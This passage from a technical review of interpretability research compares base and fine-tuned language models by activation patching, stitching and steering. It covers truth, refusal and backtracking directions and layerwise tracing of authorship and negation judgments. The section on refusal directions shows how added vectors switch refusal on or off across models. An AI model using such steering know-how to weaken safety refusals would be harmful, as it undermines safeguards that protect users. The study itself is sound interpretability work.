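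Attention and feed-forward blocks respond differently to different inputs, so an interaction of exactly zero would be unusual. In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) apply the same kind of subtraction to the layers of a single model, skipping layers instead of exchanging weights. They compare the result of running two neighbouring layers together to the results of running each alone. The remainder, or joint part, is the amount by which the first layer changes the second layer's update. In seven models, the size of the joint part averaged 0.30 to 0.43 of the second layer's update at the earliest checkpoint and 0.52 to 0.80 at the end of pretraining. They also measured joint parts for groups of up to six layers. In all 35 comparisons, deleting these parts raised the models' perplexity (their error in predicting text) more than deleting random vectors of the same size.

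Because layers already depend on one another before fine-tuning, we should expect a nonzero interaction between a base model and its fine-tuned version. The size and sign of the interaction are informative mainly in comparison with other models, prompts or patch sites.

Different mechanisms can produce the same interaction. In the invented example, the interaction of 2.2 is a loss of 3.2 minus a gain of 1. It would also be 2.2 if the fine-tuned state lowered the base model's score by 2.2 and the base state made no difference to the fine-tuned model. The formula subtracts both hybrid scores, so any damage from joining mismatched parts raises the interaction. Changing the metric can also alter it. All four scores are therefore worth reporting.

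### Zhou's comparison of earlier and later layers

Zhou (2026) makes the most extensive use of the four combinations, in *Instruction Tuning Changes How Upstream State Conditions Late Readout*, later retitled *Same Targets, Different Computation*. Zhou asks whether the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's later layers work on their own or only together with the changes to its earlier layers.

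Zhou gives the base and fine-tuned models the same plain-text prompt and appends their most likely next token for as long as both models have the same one. At the first difference, Zhou measures the logit margin of the fine-tuned model's token over the base model's token. After "What causes the seasons?", for example, OLMo 2 7B and its instruction-tuned version first differ at the fourth token, where the base model's most likely token is "axis" and the tuned model's is "tilt".

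Zhou splits each network at about 60% of its depth and swaps the residual stream there at all positions, which is the same as model stitching. All four combinations of early and late layers use the fine-tuned model's final normalisation and output layer, so the output layer can't create an interaction by itself.

The main test covers five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The 600 prompts are ordinary requests to an assistant, formatting instructions and safety questions. Replacing the base model's late layers with the fine-tuned ones raises the margin by 0.76 logits on the base state and by 2.44 on the fine-tuned state. The difference between these increases, the interaction, averages 1.68 logits, with a 95% interval of 1.60 to 1.76. Across the five pairs, it ranges from 1.25 in Llama 3.1 8B to 2.53 in Mistral 7B.

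The unpatched models differ by 4.99 logits on average. Putting the fine-tuned state into the base model closes 51% of that gap, leaving 2.44 logits. Putting the base state into the fine-tuned model closes 85%, leaving 0.76. Transfer at this depth is therefore substantial in both directions, though greater from the base model to the fine-tuned one.

When the fine-tuned late layers run on the base state, they change the top token in 49% of cases, almost as often as on the fine-tuned state (53%). But they bring the fine-tuned model's own choice to the top in only 22% of cases, compared with 51% on the fine-tuned state. On the base state, they more often promote some other token.

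On a separate set of factual and reasoning prompts, the fine-tuned late layers lowered the margin by 1.18 on the base state, whereas on the main set they raised it on both states. The interaction was 1.81, similar to that of the main set, so a reader could not distinguish the two sets by the interaction alone.

### Seven models from one base

Zhou then compared seven models fine-tuned from the same base, Llama-3.1-8B, on a broader set of 1,400 prompts.

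| Model | Further training | Interaction (logits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | mathematics problems | −0.54 | −0.67 to −0.41 |
| Tulu SFT | supervised fine-tuning | +0.46 | +0.42 to +0.50 |
| R1-Distill | outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | +1.39 | +1.27 to +1.51 |
| Meta Instruct | Meta's own instruction tuning | +1.57 | +1.45 to +1.69 |
| Hermes-3 | general instruction tuning | +1.65 | +1.56 to +1.74 |
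| Tulu DPO | Tulu SFT, then DPO | +1.73 | +1.64 to +1.83 |
| Tulu Final | Tulu DPO, then reinforcement learning | +2.20 | +2.09 to +2.32 |

The three Tulu models are successive stages of one training process, so the table contains five independent cases.

OpenMath2 is the most useful comparison because its late layers have a strong effect without a positive interaction. On mathematics prompts, they add 3.43 logits when run on the base model's state and 3.28 when run on OpenMath2's own state. The interaction is the difference between these, −0.15, which is within the margin of error. The Tulu models and Meta Instruct have an average interaction of +1.67 on the same prompts. An experiment inside any of these fine-tuned models would find strong late layers. Only the hybrid run with the base state shows that OpenMath2's late layers work on either state, while the other models' late layers work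 much better on their own.

One explanation, which Zhou offers as a hypothesis, is that the base model already represents what a mathematics answer needs and OpenMath2's late layers make better use of it. OpenMath2 differs from the other models in its data, training method and range of tasks, and any of these differences could be responsible.

To test whether any further training produces the pattern, Zhou trained the same base on code and on biomedical text. Prediction loss on new text from each field fell by nearly 5%, but the interactions on general prompts were only −0.002 for the code model and +0.018 for the biomedical model. On biomedical prompts the biomedical model reached +0.28, so training on a subject can produce some dependence within that subject. These controls are weaker evidence than OpenMath2, whose late layers had clearly changed, because a model whose late layers had barely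 changed would also show an interaction near zero.

Zhou also measured the interaction after each stage of two training processes, holding the prompts and the two competing tokens fixed. In Tulu, the interaction was 0.42 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.22 after DPO and 1.46 after reinforcement learning. In OLMo 2 7B, it was 0.77, 1.63 and 1.92 after the same stages. The DPO stage therefore added more than 40% of the final interaction in both. Altaf found that DPO changed the weights of the smaller OLMo 2 1B by less than half a percent, so a stage that barely changes the weights may still contribute much of the interaction.

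The tokens in this comparison come from the first disagreement between the base and final models, which favours the final checkpoint. Zhou repeated the Tulu comparison with tokens from the disagreement between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model. The order was the same, at 0.40, 1.15 and 1.32. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of DPO, because each stage starts from the previous one and uses different data.

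### Identical responses, different requests

Released models differ in too many ways to show what causes an interaction, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. It used short problems with four possible answer formats: plain text, JSON, XML, and the answer spelled backwards. One group of models learned to produce the format requested in an ordinary instruction. Another group learned invented codes such as "DAX", each standing for one format. Both groups trained on 1,928 examples with identical responses, and both followed the requests at least 99.8% of the time.

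Zhou trained three models per group on each of two bases, with different random seeds, and tested them on 468 new cases. The interactions, in logits, were:

| Base model | Seed | Familiar instruction | Invented code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
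| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

The average difference is +5.56 on Qwen and +4.18 on Llama. Zhou suggests that a familiar instruction leads the base model to represent the requested format, so the fine-tuned late layers can use the base state. With an invented code, the fine-tuned model's earlier layers first have to determine which format the code stands for. If so, two models can learn the same outputs but divide the computation differently between their layers.

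The difference has the same direction in all six comparisons, but its size varies. On Qwen, it ranges from 3.05 to 9.50 depending only on the random seed. On Llama, five of the six interactions are negative, including two of the three for invented codes. The experiment therefore supports the claim that codes raise the interaction, but not the stronger claim that codes make the fine-tuned state and late layers depend on each other to have their effect, because in most of the Llama models their effects still overlap.

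The choice of the competing token also affects the result. Zhou's first analysis compared the correct token with the base model's favourite alternative under each prompt, but the two groups had the same alternative in only 2 of 468 cases. Zhou therefore switched to a shared alternative for both groups before pooling the results. If only the correct token's logit is used, the difference is +4.13 on Llama but only +2.15 on Qwen (interval 0.06 to 5.05).

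These figures are also hard to compare because they are in logits rather than shares of the gap. The base model can't have learned what "DAX" means, so its gap is probably larger on codes than on ordinary instructions, and a larger gap allows a larger interaction. Dividing each interaction by its gap would show how much of the difference remains.

### Checks on the interaction

Fine-tuning might have rotated the model's internal coordinates, so that each model's late layers process the other's state incorrectly. That would lower both hybrid scores and create a positive interaction even if the two states contained the same information. Zhou fitted a rotation that best aligned the two models' states and repeated the test on separate data. The interaction was 1.609 without the rotation and 1.615 with it. This rules out a single rotation of the whole space as the explanation, but not more complicated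 mismatches.

Zhou also inserted changes of matched size with their entries shuffled and their signs randomly flipped. These scrambled changes produced 0.31 times the original effect. Most of the interaction therefore depends on the content of the state, but general disturbance may account for part of it.

The interaction was positive in all five families at every boundary Zhou tested, from 40% of the network's depth to the final layer, so its sign does not depend on the choice of 60%. It averaged 1.67 at the 40% boundary, peaked at 1.80 at 50%, and fell to 0.84 at 90% and 0.34 when only the last layer counted as late. We would expect this decline if many layers contribute.

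The first disagreement between two models might be an unusual place to measure. At randomly chosen later disagreements in four of the families, the interaction was 1.01, which is 56% of its value at the first disagreement (1.79). It was 1.51 when the preceding text came from the instruction-tuned model and 1.49 when that text came from the base model. Scoring the same pair of tokens before the models had diverged gave 3% of the original value. The interaction is therefore also positive at later disagreements, but the headline figure of 1.68 was measured where it is especially large.

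Scoring all four combinations with the base model's output layer instead of the fine-tuned one changed the five-family average only from 1.68 to 1.70. But when Zhou scored eight further tokens on mathematics prompts for OpenMath2, the interaction was −4.67 with OpenMath2's output layer and +1.81 with the base model's. The finding that OpenMath2's late layers work equally well on either state therefore holds for the first token but may not extend to longer answers.

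Longer continuations strengthened the result for the instruction-tuned Llama models. Zhou let each model write a short continuation after the disputed token and scored both texts with all four combinations. The interaction rose from 1.17 for the first token alone to 2.71 over eight tokens in the same cases. The disputed token also affects final answers somewhat. Meta Instruct answered 74.9% of GSM8K problems correctly when Zhou forced it to use its own preferred token and then continue normally, compared with 71.7% when it had to use the base model's token.

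Some evidence points to a mechanism behind the arithmetic. Zhou trained crosscoders, which describe two models' activations with one shared set of sparse features, on the outputs of the last feed-forward blocks. In the three families where the crosscoders were accurate enough, removing 200 selected features reduced the interaction in those final layers by 26% to 48%. Copying the same features from the fine-tuned model into the hybrid run that used the base state recovered only 8% of N, the margin lost by using that state. The features are therefore part of the explanation, but most of the loss remains unexplained.

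Zhou's measurements cover only single next-token choices and short fixed continuations, so they don't show how a hybrid model behaves when it generates text freely. The instruction-tuned models received plain text without their usual chat format. Apart from the controlled experiment and the two models trained on code and biomedical text, the comparisons are between released models whose training differs in many respects at once.

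### When an interaction near zero is uninformative

OpenMath2's near-zero interaction on mathematics prompts is informative because both effects behind it are large, whereas a patch that does almost nothing also gives an interaction near zero. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) ran a four-way test on two checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one after supervised fine-tuning and the other after all post-training. The task was addition, and the patch was meant to change the carry, the 1 that passes from one column of digits to the next.

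Dalton copied the residual stream at eight token positions from a problem with the opposite carry. The metric was how far the recipient moved towards the digit implied by the new carry, minus the effect of a patch from the same donor on the original problem. This subtraction removes disturbance caused merely by patching between the two checkpoints. The four combinations of donor and recipient gave effects of 0.21 to 0.38 nats, with an interaction of −0.025 (interval −0.084 to 0.030).

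Those figures come from an exploratory analysis of 15 pairs of problems. In the main test, on 64 controlled pairs, the average effect within each checkpoint was slightly below zero, and the patch never produced the complete answer that the new carry implied. The near-zero interaction is therefore weak evidence that the two checkpoints handle carries in the same way.

Dalton's test of written reasoning is more informative. The supervised fine-tuned checkpoint and the final checkpoint each wrote solutions to 100 addition problems, and each then finished the problems from its own solutions and from the other's. Compared with the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint's solutions, the final checkpoint's solutions raised accuracy from 89% to 96% when the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint read them, and from 91% to 95% when the final checkpoint did. The interaction, the second gain minus the first, is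 −3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 1. Both checkpoints benefited from the better solutions, although scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference between the gains to appear.

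## One-way transfer of facts, truth judgments, refusal and backtracking

Du and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning created new representations of facts because, in the patches between true and false statements described earlier, the base model's states work in the fine-tuned model but the fine-tuned states fail in the base model. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what else changed in the patched states and on how each model responds to its own states.

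### Where each model holds a fact

Before patching between models, Du and colleagues patched within each one. At every layer and position, they patched activations from the model's run on a true statement into its run on the matching false one, to find which sites moved the answer towards TRUE. They did this for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and two fine-tuned versions of each, one fully instruction-tuned (Instruct) and one with supervised fine-tuning only (SFT).

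The three positions that consistently mattered were the subject, the object and the last token. The object is the same word in both statements ("France" in the example of Paris and Seattle), so its state can matter only because it contains information about the city before it. At the last token, the late layers probably hold the answer. The maps therefore show where a model uses a fact as well as where it stores one.

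The base and fine-tuned maps are very similar. Across seven sets of statements, including one taken from the fine-tuning data, their correlations range from 0.979 to 0.998 in the Llama family. In the Mistral family they range from 0.968 to 0.999, apart from one value of −0.08. In that case, the SFT model gave TRUE an average probability of 78% on false statements, so even irrelevant patches seemed to succeed.

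These correlations are a weaker test than they look, because Du and colleagues divided each map's range into 20 bins and set the lower ten to zero before comparing. A site at 45% of the range counts the same as one with no effect, and shared zeros raise the correlation. For statements about cities, the Llama base and Instruct maps correlate at 0.992 but differ by 0.4 at one site, on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps show that the same sites matter in both models, but the models can still encode the fact differently at those sites.

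### From a failed patch to "new representations"

Du and colleagues tested this by patching between the models, and report that patches from the base model into the fine-tuned models almost always succeeded, while patches in the other direction often failed. In slides from an April 2025 talk, they say that base states work almost as well in the Instruct model as its own states do, and call the reverse transfer "much less effective".

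Their conclusion is that the base model's representations of facts still work after fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning also develops new ones. The argument has four steps:

1. In each model, the model's own true-statement state moves the answer towards TRUE, so the site holds usable information.
2. The base state also works in the fine-tuned model, so that model's later layers can still use the base model's encoding.
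3. The fine-tuned state often fails in the base model, so the base model's later layers can't make full use of it.
4. The fine-tuned state must therefore represent the fact in a new way.

The experiments support the first three steps, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. A patched state contains everything the donor computed at that position, not only the fact. Step 3 shows that fine-tuning changed something that matters to the base model's later layers. That could be the encoding of the fact or something unrelated to it.

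The crossed-input design makes these possibilities hard to separate, because the statement and the donor model change together, and the second change could cancel the benefit of the first. An additional patch would separate them:

```
effect of the fact = m( B(false) with h_F(true) ) - m( B(false) with h_F(false) )
```

Suppose the base model's log ratio of TRUE to FALSE is −2 on a false statement, and patching in its own true-statement state raises this to +2. Patching in the fine-tuned model's true-statement state leaves it at −2. If the fine-tuned model's *false*-statement state lowers the ratio to −6, the fact has moved the ratio by four, as much as it does within the base model, and the apparent failure would come from a general shift in the fine-tuned states. If the false-statement state also leaves the ratio at −2, the base model can't use the fact in that form. Dalton made this kind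 of subtraction in the carry experiment. Du and colleagues instead compare the patch with one from the base model's own true-statement state, which gives the same result in both cases and so can't distinguish them.

The base model may also be worse at judging statements in general, though that can't be the whole explanation, because patching in its own states works. Its later layers may also handle a narrower range of states than the fine-tuned model's do. The fine-tuned model's later layers started as copies of the base model's, which pretraining had fitted to base states, and then adapted as fine-tuning changed the states they received. The base model's later layers never processed fine-tuned states, so almost any drift in those states could produce the asymmetry, even if the fact were still represented in the same way.

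Saturation of the metric is a smaller concern, because the log ratio of two token probabilities equals the difference between their logits, which doesn't level off near certainty as a probability does. The binning could matter more, because it makes a patch that recovers 45% of the range look the same as one that recovers nothing. A "failed" patch may therefore have transferred part of the effect.

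Du and colleagues suggest that developers could correct outdated facts in a base model and carry the edits over to its fine-tuned version. This proposal needs only step 2, so it doesn't depend on whether fine-tuning created new representations.

### The truth direction

Replacing a whole state changes everything at a position. Steering is narrower, because it adds one vector to the recipient's state and leaves the rest in place. Du and colleagues computed a truth direction for each model by subtracting its average state on false statements from its average state on true ones. This direction should move an answer towards TRUE when added and towards FALSE when subtracted.

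They scored the effect as the change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) divided by the largest change possible. Each direction came from five sets of statements, and the test used a sixth. These are two of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test statements | Base model, own direction | SFT model, own / base direction | Instruct model, own / base direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.83 | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
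| Spanish vocabulary | 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.81 |

On all six sets, the base model's direction scored between 0.03 lower and 0.04 higher than the fine-tuned model's own direction. The differences stayed below 0.04 when Du and colleagues chose the best multiplier for each direction separately.

They also used the directions as probes, simple classifiers that label a statement true or false from a model's internal state. Probes from the base model were 81% to 99% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's states, always within four percentage points of the Instruct model's own probes. Transfer was less reliable in the larger Llama-2-13B, where the base probe scored 63% on scientific facts, compared with 79% for the Instruct model's own probe.

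The Llama-3.1 probes are relevant to step 4 because they show that the Instruct model's states still separate true from false statements along the base model's direction. If those states do not transfer to the base model, the reason is probably not that the truth judgment has moved to an entirely new direction. This evidence is indirect because the probes read one layer at the end of a statement, while many of the patches replaced the state at the city's name. The base model's later layers may also depend on more than this one direction.

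All of these tests apply the base model's direction to fine-tuned models, so they don't show that transfer works both ways. Adding the Instruct model's truth direction to the base model would be a useful experiment. The two directions are nearly parallel, so it would probably work. If it did work at a site where patching in whole Instruct states still failed, the obstacle would have to be something in those states other than the truth direction.

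### Refusal

Refusal directions transfer much less well from base to fine-tuned models. Du and colleagues computed a direction for each model from its average states on harmful and harmless requests, then added it while the model answered 100 harmless requests. The table shows the share of answers that began with a refusal phrase such as "I can't".

| Fine-tuned model | No added direction | Own direction | Base model's direction |
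|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-2-13B, instruction-tuned | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2% | 75% | 9% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. But the base model's direction may also be a poor estimate. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 21% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, so the difference between its average states may mostly reflect the topic of the requests and only partly a tendency to refuse. The direction does capture something about refusal, because it raised the base model's own refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. But it could be a mixture of topic and refusal that triggers refusal in some models and not in others.

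The 85% in the SFT model is the odd result. Du and colleagues suggest that this model is more inclined to refuse and that DPO reduced the inclination in the Instruct model. But the Instruct model refused 98% of harmless requests when steered with the SFT model's direction, which counts against this explanation because it shows that the Instruct model is not hard to steer towards refusal. The SFT model also comes from the Tulu project and the Instruct model from Meta, so they are not consecutive stages of one training process and differ in much more than DPO.

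The length of the refusal direction may also matter. Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length. A base model that responds similarly to harmful and harmless requests would give a shorter vector, which would have a weaker effect. Testing several multipliers, as they did for truth, would show whether the base direction points the wrong way for the Instruct model or is just too short.

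Du and colleagues state that refusal directions transfer effectively from fine-tuned models to base models but not the other way. Their refusal experiments test only transfer into fine-tuned models. For transfer into base models, they rely on *Base LLMs refuse too*, a forum post by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) that compared three base models with their chat versions. The base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average and the chat models 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones.

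Kissane and colleagues steered the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B by adding refusal directions taken from either the base or the chat model. The base models then refused more than 88% of harmful requests, and they also refused harmless ones. The harmless requests are the clearer test because the base models rarely refused them without steering. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat fine-tuning reinforces a mechanism these base models already have.

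Du and colleagues tested transfer the other way on the same two model pairs, so the studies together cover all four combinations of source and target model. The chat model's direction works in both models, whereas the base model's direction works in the base model but only weakly in the chat model. The two studies' results are not strictly comparable, because they used different prompts and Kissane and colleagues tuned the multiplier.

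Fine-tuning can both reinforce the refusal mechanism and change the refusal direction if a model has several routes to refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models along four distinct directions and gets a different style of refusal from each. A low similarity between the base and chat directions therefore doesn't show that one replaced the other, because fine-tuning may have strengthened a route that the base model already had but seldom used.

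LLaMA 1 7B, the third base model in the forum post, fits this explanation. Chat-model refusals tended to be long and moralising, while the base model's own direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help. Counting opening phrases can fail to distinguish the two.

It is also unclear how much these base models had already been trained on refusals. Commenters on the post noted that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models, and suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. This would make it less surprising that a chat model's direction works in the base model. But text from ChatGPT can't explain every case, because LLaMA 1's pretraining data predates ChatGPT and that model still refused about half of the harmful requests.

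### Backtracking

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, write something like "Wait", and try another approach. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B.

The reasoning model generated solutions to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran both models on these solutions. To get a direction for each model, they took the average state shortly before a backtracking sentence and subtracted the average state over the full solutions. The best results came from layer 10, using the states 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began, which usually cover the start of the previous sentence. The two models' directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

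Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as much as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant and that fine-tuning taught the model to use it to trigger backtracking.

Ward and colleagues tested whether any disturbance would make a reasoning model say "Wait". They tried random noise, the average activation, an amplified copy of the current state, and directions taken from sentences that set up a problem or made a deduction. The backtracking direction had a much larger effect than any of these. Noise did have some effect, however, so backtracking seems fairly easy to trigger in the reasoning model.

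To check whether the direction simply raises the score of the word "wait", Ward and colleagues projected it onto the output vocabulary. They found no significant boost for "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did boost such words but were less effective for steering. The layer-10 direction therefore seems to act through later computation in the reasoning model, which the base model lacks or uses differently.

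It is unknown what the direction represents. It was active throughout the reasoning model's ordinary text and did not reliably predict backtracking, so Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several triggers. The base model's direction comes from text that the reasoning model wrote, so it shows only that the base model's states differ just before another model changes course, perhaps because the preceding sentence sounds uncertain. It is not evidence that the base model has an unused plan to backtrack.

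The measure of backtracking is also rough. Ward and colleagues counted the words "wait" and "hmm". GPT-4o agreed that 63% of the sentences flagged this way in unsteered text were backtracking, and 48% at the strongest steering level in the comparison. The researchers checked flagged sentences themselves and confirmed about 83%. A base model that reconsidered an answer without using either word would score zero.

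### The same one-way result from different causes

The cases differ most clearly when the table includes each model's response to its own state or direction:

| | Base source in base model | Fine-tuned source in base model | Base source in fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned source in fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | works | often fails | works | works |
| Refusal (Qwen and Gemma) | works | works | weak | works |
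| Backtracking | fails | fails | works | works |

The two middle columns show the patches between models. In those columns, facts and backtracking look the same, because the base source works in the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuned source fails in the base model. The first column distinguishes them. For facts, the base model can use its own state but not the fine-tuned one, which shows that the two states differ in a way that affects its output. For backtracking, the base model fails with either direction, so the failure of the reasoning model's direction is not evidence of a new representation. The relevant change is in how the model uses the direction.

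If "works" counts as 1 and the other entries as 0, the interaction is +1 for facts, +1 for refusal and 0 for backtracking. Facts and refusal have the same value, but their transfers fail in opposite directions. The fine-tuned state for facts works poorly in the base model, whereas the base model's refusal direction has only a weak effect in the chat model.

The zero result for backtracking applies only to this direction and behaviour. When Zhou swapped the whole residual stream between Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill, the interaction was clearly positive, so the reasoning model's later layers depend on other changes in its earlier layers.

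## At which layer and which words the difference is carried

The effect of copying a whole state depends on the layer and the position in the prompt, as it did for Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction. In one model discussed below, copying the fine-tuned model's states for a single sentence transfers 82% of the difference at layer 12 and none at layer 20. Information moves between positions from layer to layer, so a patch has an effect only if later computation still uses the patched state.

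### How information moves through a prompt

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the subject's embeddings and then restored one clean state at a time. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer-15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the state at the prompt's final token also helped, but only in the last layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same early and late sites in four newer models.

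There can be a stage in between. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) patched between true and false statements like those Du and colleagues used. In LLaMA-2-13B, patching the states at the city name, at the end of the statement or at the end of the prompt moved the answer towards TRUE. The states at the end of the statement probably represent whether the whole statement is true.

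The token position where a patch works changes with layer depth. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) asked three models to complete "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". Patches from this prompt into one about an actor worked at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late layers.

A patch can also come too early. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied words that the tokenizer splits into two tokens and found that patching the second token before layer 1 had no effect, because that token had not yet received any information from the first. Patching the output of layer 1's attention at the second token closed 53% of the gap.

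### A three-layer example

Suppose a prompt has three positions: a text, a question and an end. Layer 1 computes a value *t* at the text. Layer 2 reads *t* and writes *r* × *t* at the question, where *r* is the strength of the reading. Layer 3 copies that value to the end, which gives the score.

In the fine-tuned model, *t* is 5 and *r* is 1, so the score is 5. Suppose the base model differs only in the text value, with *t* = 0, so its score is 0. A same-input patch then transfers these shares of the difference, in either direction:

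| Patch after | Text | Question | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Layer 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Layer 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

After layer 2, the text states still differ between the models, but patching them has no effect. The question's states already contain the recipient's own value by then, and no later layer takes information from the text again.

Now suppose that fine-tuning changed the reading instead, so the base model has *t* = 5 and *r* = 0. Or it may have changed both, so the base model has *t* = 0 and *r* = 0. The base model scores 0 in every case, but the patches differ:

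| What fine-tuning changed | Text after layer 1, into base / into fine-tuned | Question after layer 2, into base / into fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Text value | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Reading | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Both | 0% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

When fine-tuning changed both, the text patch works in only one direction, because the base model cannot read the new value and the fine-tuned model depends on it. One layer later, patches at the question transfer fully in both directions. One-way transfer is therefore specific to a site and layer, not a property of the two models as a whole. By layer 2, patches can no longer distinguish the three cases.

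In a real transformer, later positions read earlier ones at every layer, so the effect moves from one site to the next gradually.

### Two judgments and a measure of sensitivity

Laubrock traced this movement between base models and their fine-tuned versions. The study covers two main judgments and six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 families.

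The first judgment is whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. The patching experiments used 238 textbook summaries and 300 chat messages, each message cut to 25 words. The second judgment is whether a negated statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", is true. These statements come from Marks and Tegmark's public data.

Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well a model's scores put the two classes in order. Take one AI text and one human text at random. If the AI text gets the higher "AI" score half the time, d′ is 0. A d′ of 1 means that this happens in about 76% of such pairs, and −0.5 means about 36%, so a negative value means that the order tends to be reversed. The formula is:

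```
d' = √2 · z(AUC)
```

AUC is the share of pairs in the right order, and z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A general preference for one answer doesn't affect d′, because it shifts the scores of all texts equally. This matters because, in 23 of 36 conditions, the models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

Supervised fine-tuning lowered d′ on the textbook summaries, from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus and from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2. It raised d′ on the negated statements, from −0.88 to 4.54 in Apertus and from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2.

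The two base models had the information needed to judge the negated statements, since probes separated true from false statements perfectly. But a probe trained on plain statements ranked false negated statements above true ones, so the base models' general truth direction seems to track whether city and country belong together and to ignore the "not". Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, plain and negated statements separate true from false in opposite directions, and that these directions align only in later layers. Patching the same words at different layers can therefore copy different information.

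Laubrock patched between the base and supervised fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus to study authorship. For negation, Laubrock also used the base and final versions of Gemma 3 4B and 12B. Each patch replaced the residual stream at one group of positions: the instruction before the text, the text itself, everything after the text, the final position or all positions. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, Laubrock tested 12 layers: every second layer from 2 to 16, then 20, 24, 28 and 32.

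### Authorship: the positions after the text

At layer 16, halfway through the network, patching the text states of the textbook summaries had almost no effect. The Apertus base model stayed at +0.43 with the fine-tuned model's text states. The fine-tuned model's score moved from −0.04 to −0.11 with the base model's text states.

Patching the states after the text, which cover the question and the cue "Antwort:" (answer), transferred about the whole difference or more:

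| Recipient | Unpatched | Patched after the text | Donor, unpatched | Transferred share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus base | +0.43 | −0.42 | −0.04 | 181% |
| Apertus fine-tuned | −0.04 | +0.41 | +0.43 | 96% |
| OLMo 2 base | −0.12 | −0.61 | −0.50 | 129% |
| OLMo 2 fine-tuned | −0.50 | +0.04 | −0.12 | 142% |

The short chats gave similar results. Patching the states on the chat text changed d′ by at most 0.04. Patching in the fine-tuned model's states after the text lowered d′ from −0.23 to −0.75 in the Apertus base model and raised it from −0.07 to +0.34 in the OLMo 2 base model. Fine-tuning had made Apertus worse on the chats and OLMo 2 better, so the location of the difference did not depend on whether fine-tuning helped. Patching from the base OLMo 2 into the fine-tuned one transferred only part of the difference, lowering d′ from +0.38 to +0.20.

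In OLMo 2, the states at the text tokens transferred none of the difference at any of the 12 layers. But in Apertus, they transferred 22% to 46% of it into the base model at layers 2 to 12, and 30% to 64% into the fine-tuned model at layers 4 to 12. From layer 14 onwards, they had no effect in either direction. The instruction before the text, which already names the two possible authors, also contributed in the lower layers of both models.

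Laubrock also placed the question before the text and repeated the patch at layer 16. Patching the states at the text's words still transferred little of the difference, between 3% and 22%. But patching the states after the text, which now covered only the cue "Antwort:", transferred the whole difference in only one of four cases and 42% to 49% in the others. How much of the difference is carried after the text therefore depends partly on where the question is placed in the prompt.

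### Negated statements: a different route in each model

In OLMo 2, most of the improvement on negated statements first appears in the statement and then moves to the words after it. The shares below come from 100 pairs of statements. The base model scores 0.34 on these pairs, and the fine-tuned model scores 3.09.

| Layer | Statement, into base | After the statement, into base | Statement, into fine-tuned |
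|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 82% | 37% | 62% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% | 49% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% | 6% |

Patching the states at the statement's tokens into the base model transferred only 22% of the difference at layer 10 and nothing from layer 20 onwards. By layer 20, patching the final position alone transferred 89%.

The result at layer 12 is strong evidence that fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement. Every other position and every higher layer came from the base model, and it could still use the new encoding. The original prompt asks the question first, so the states at the statement's words might have reflected the task. When Laubrock placed the statement first, these states still transferred 75% at layer 12, so the new encoding does not depend on knowing the question.

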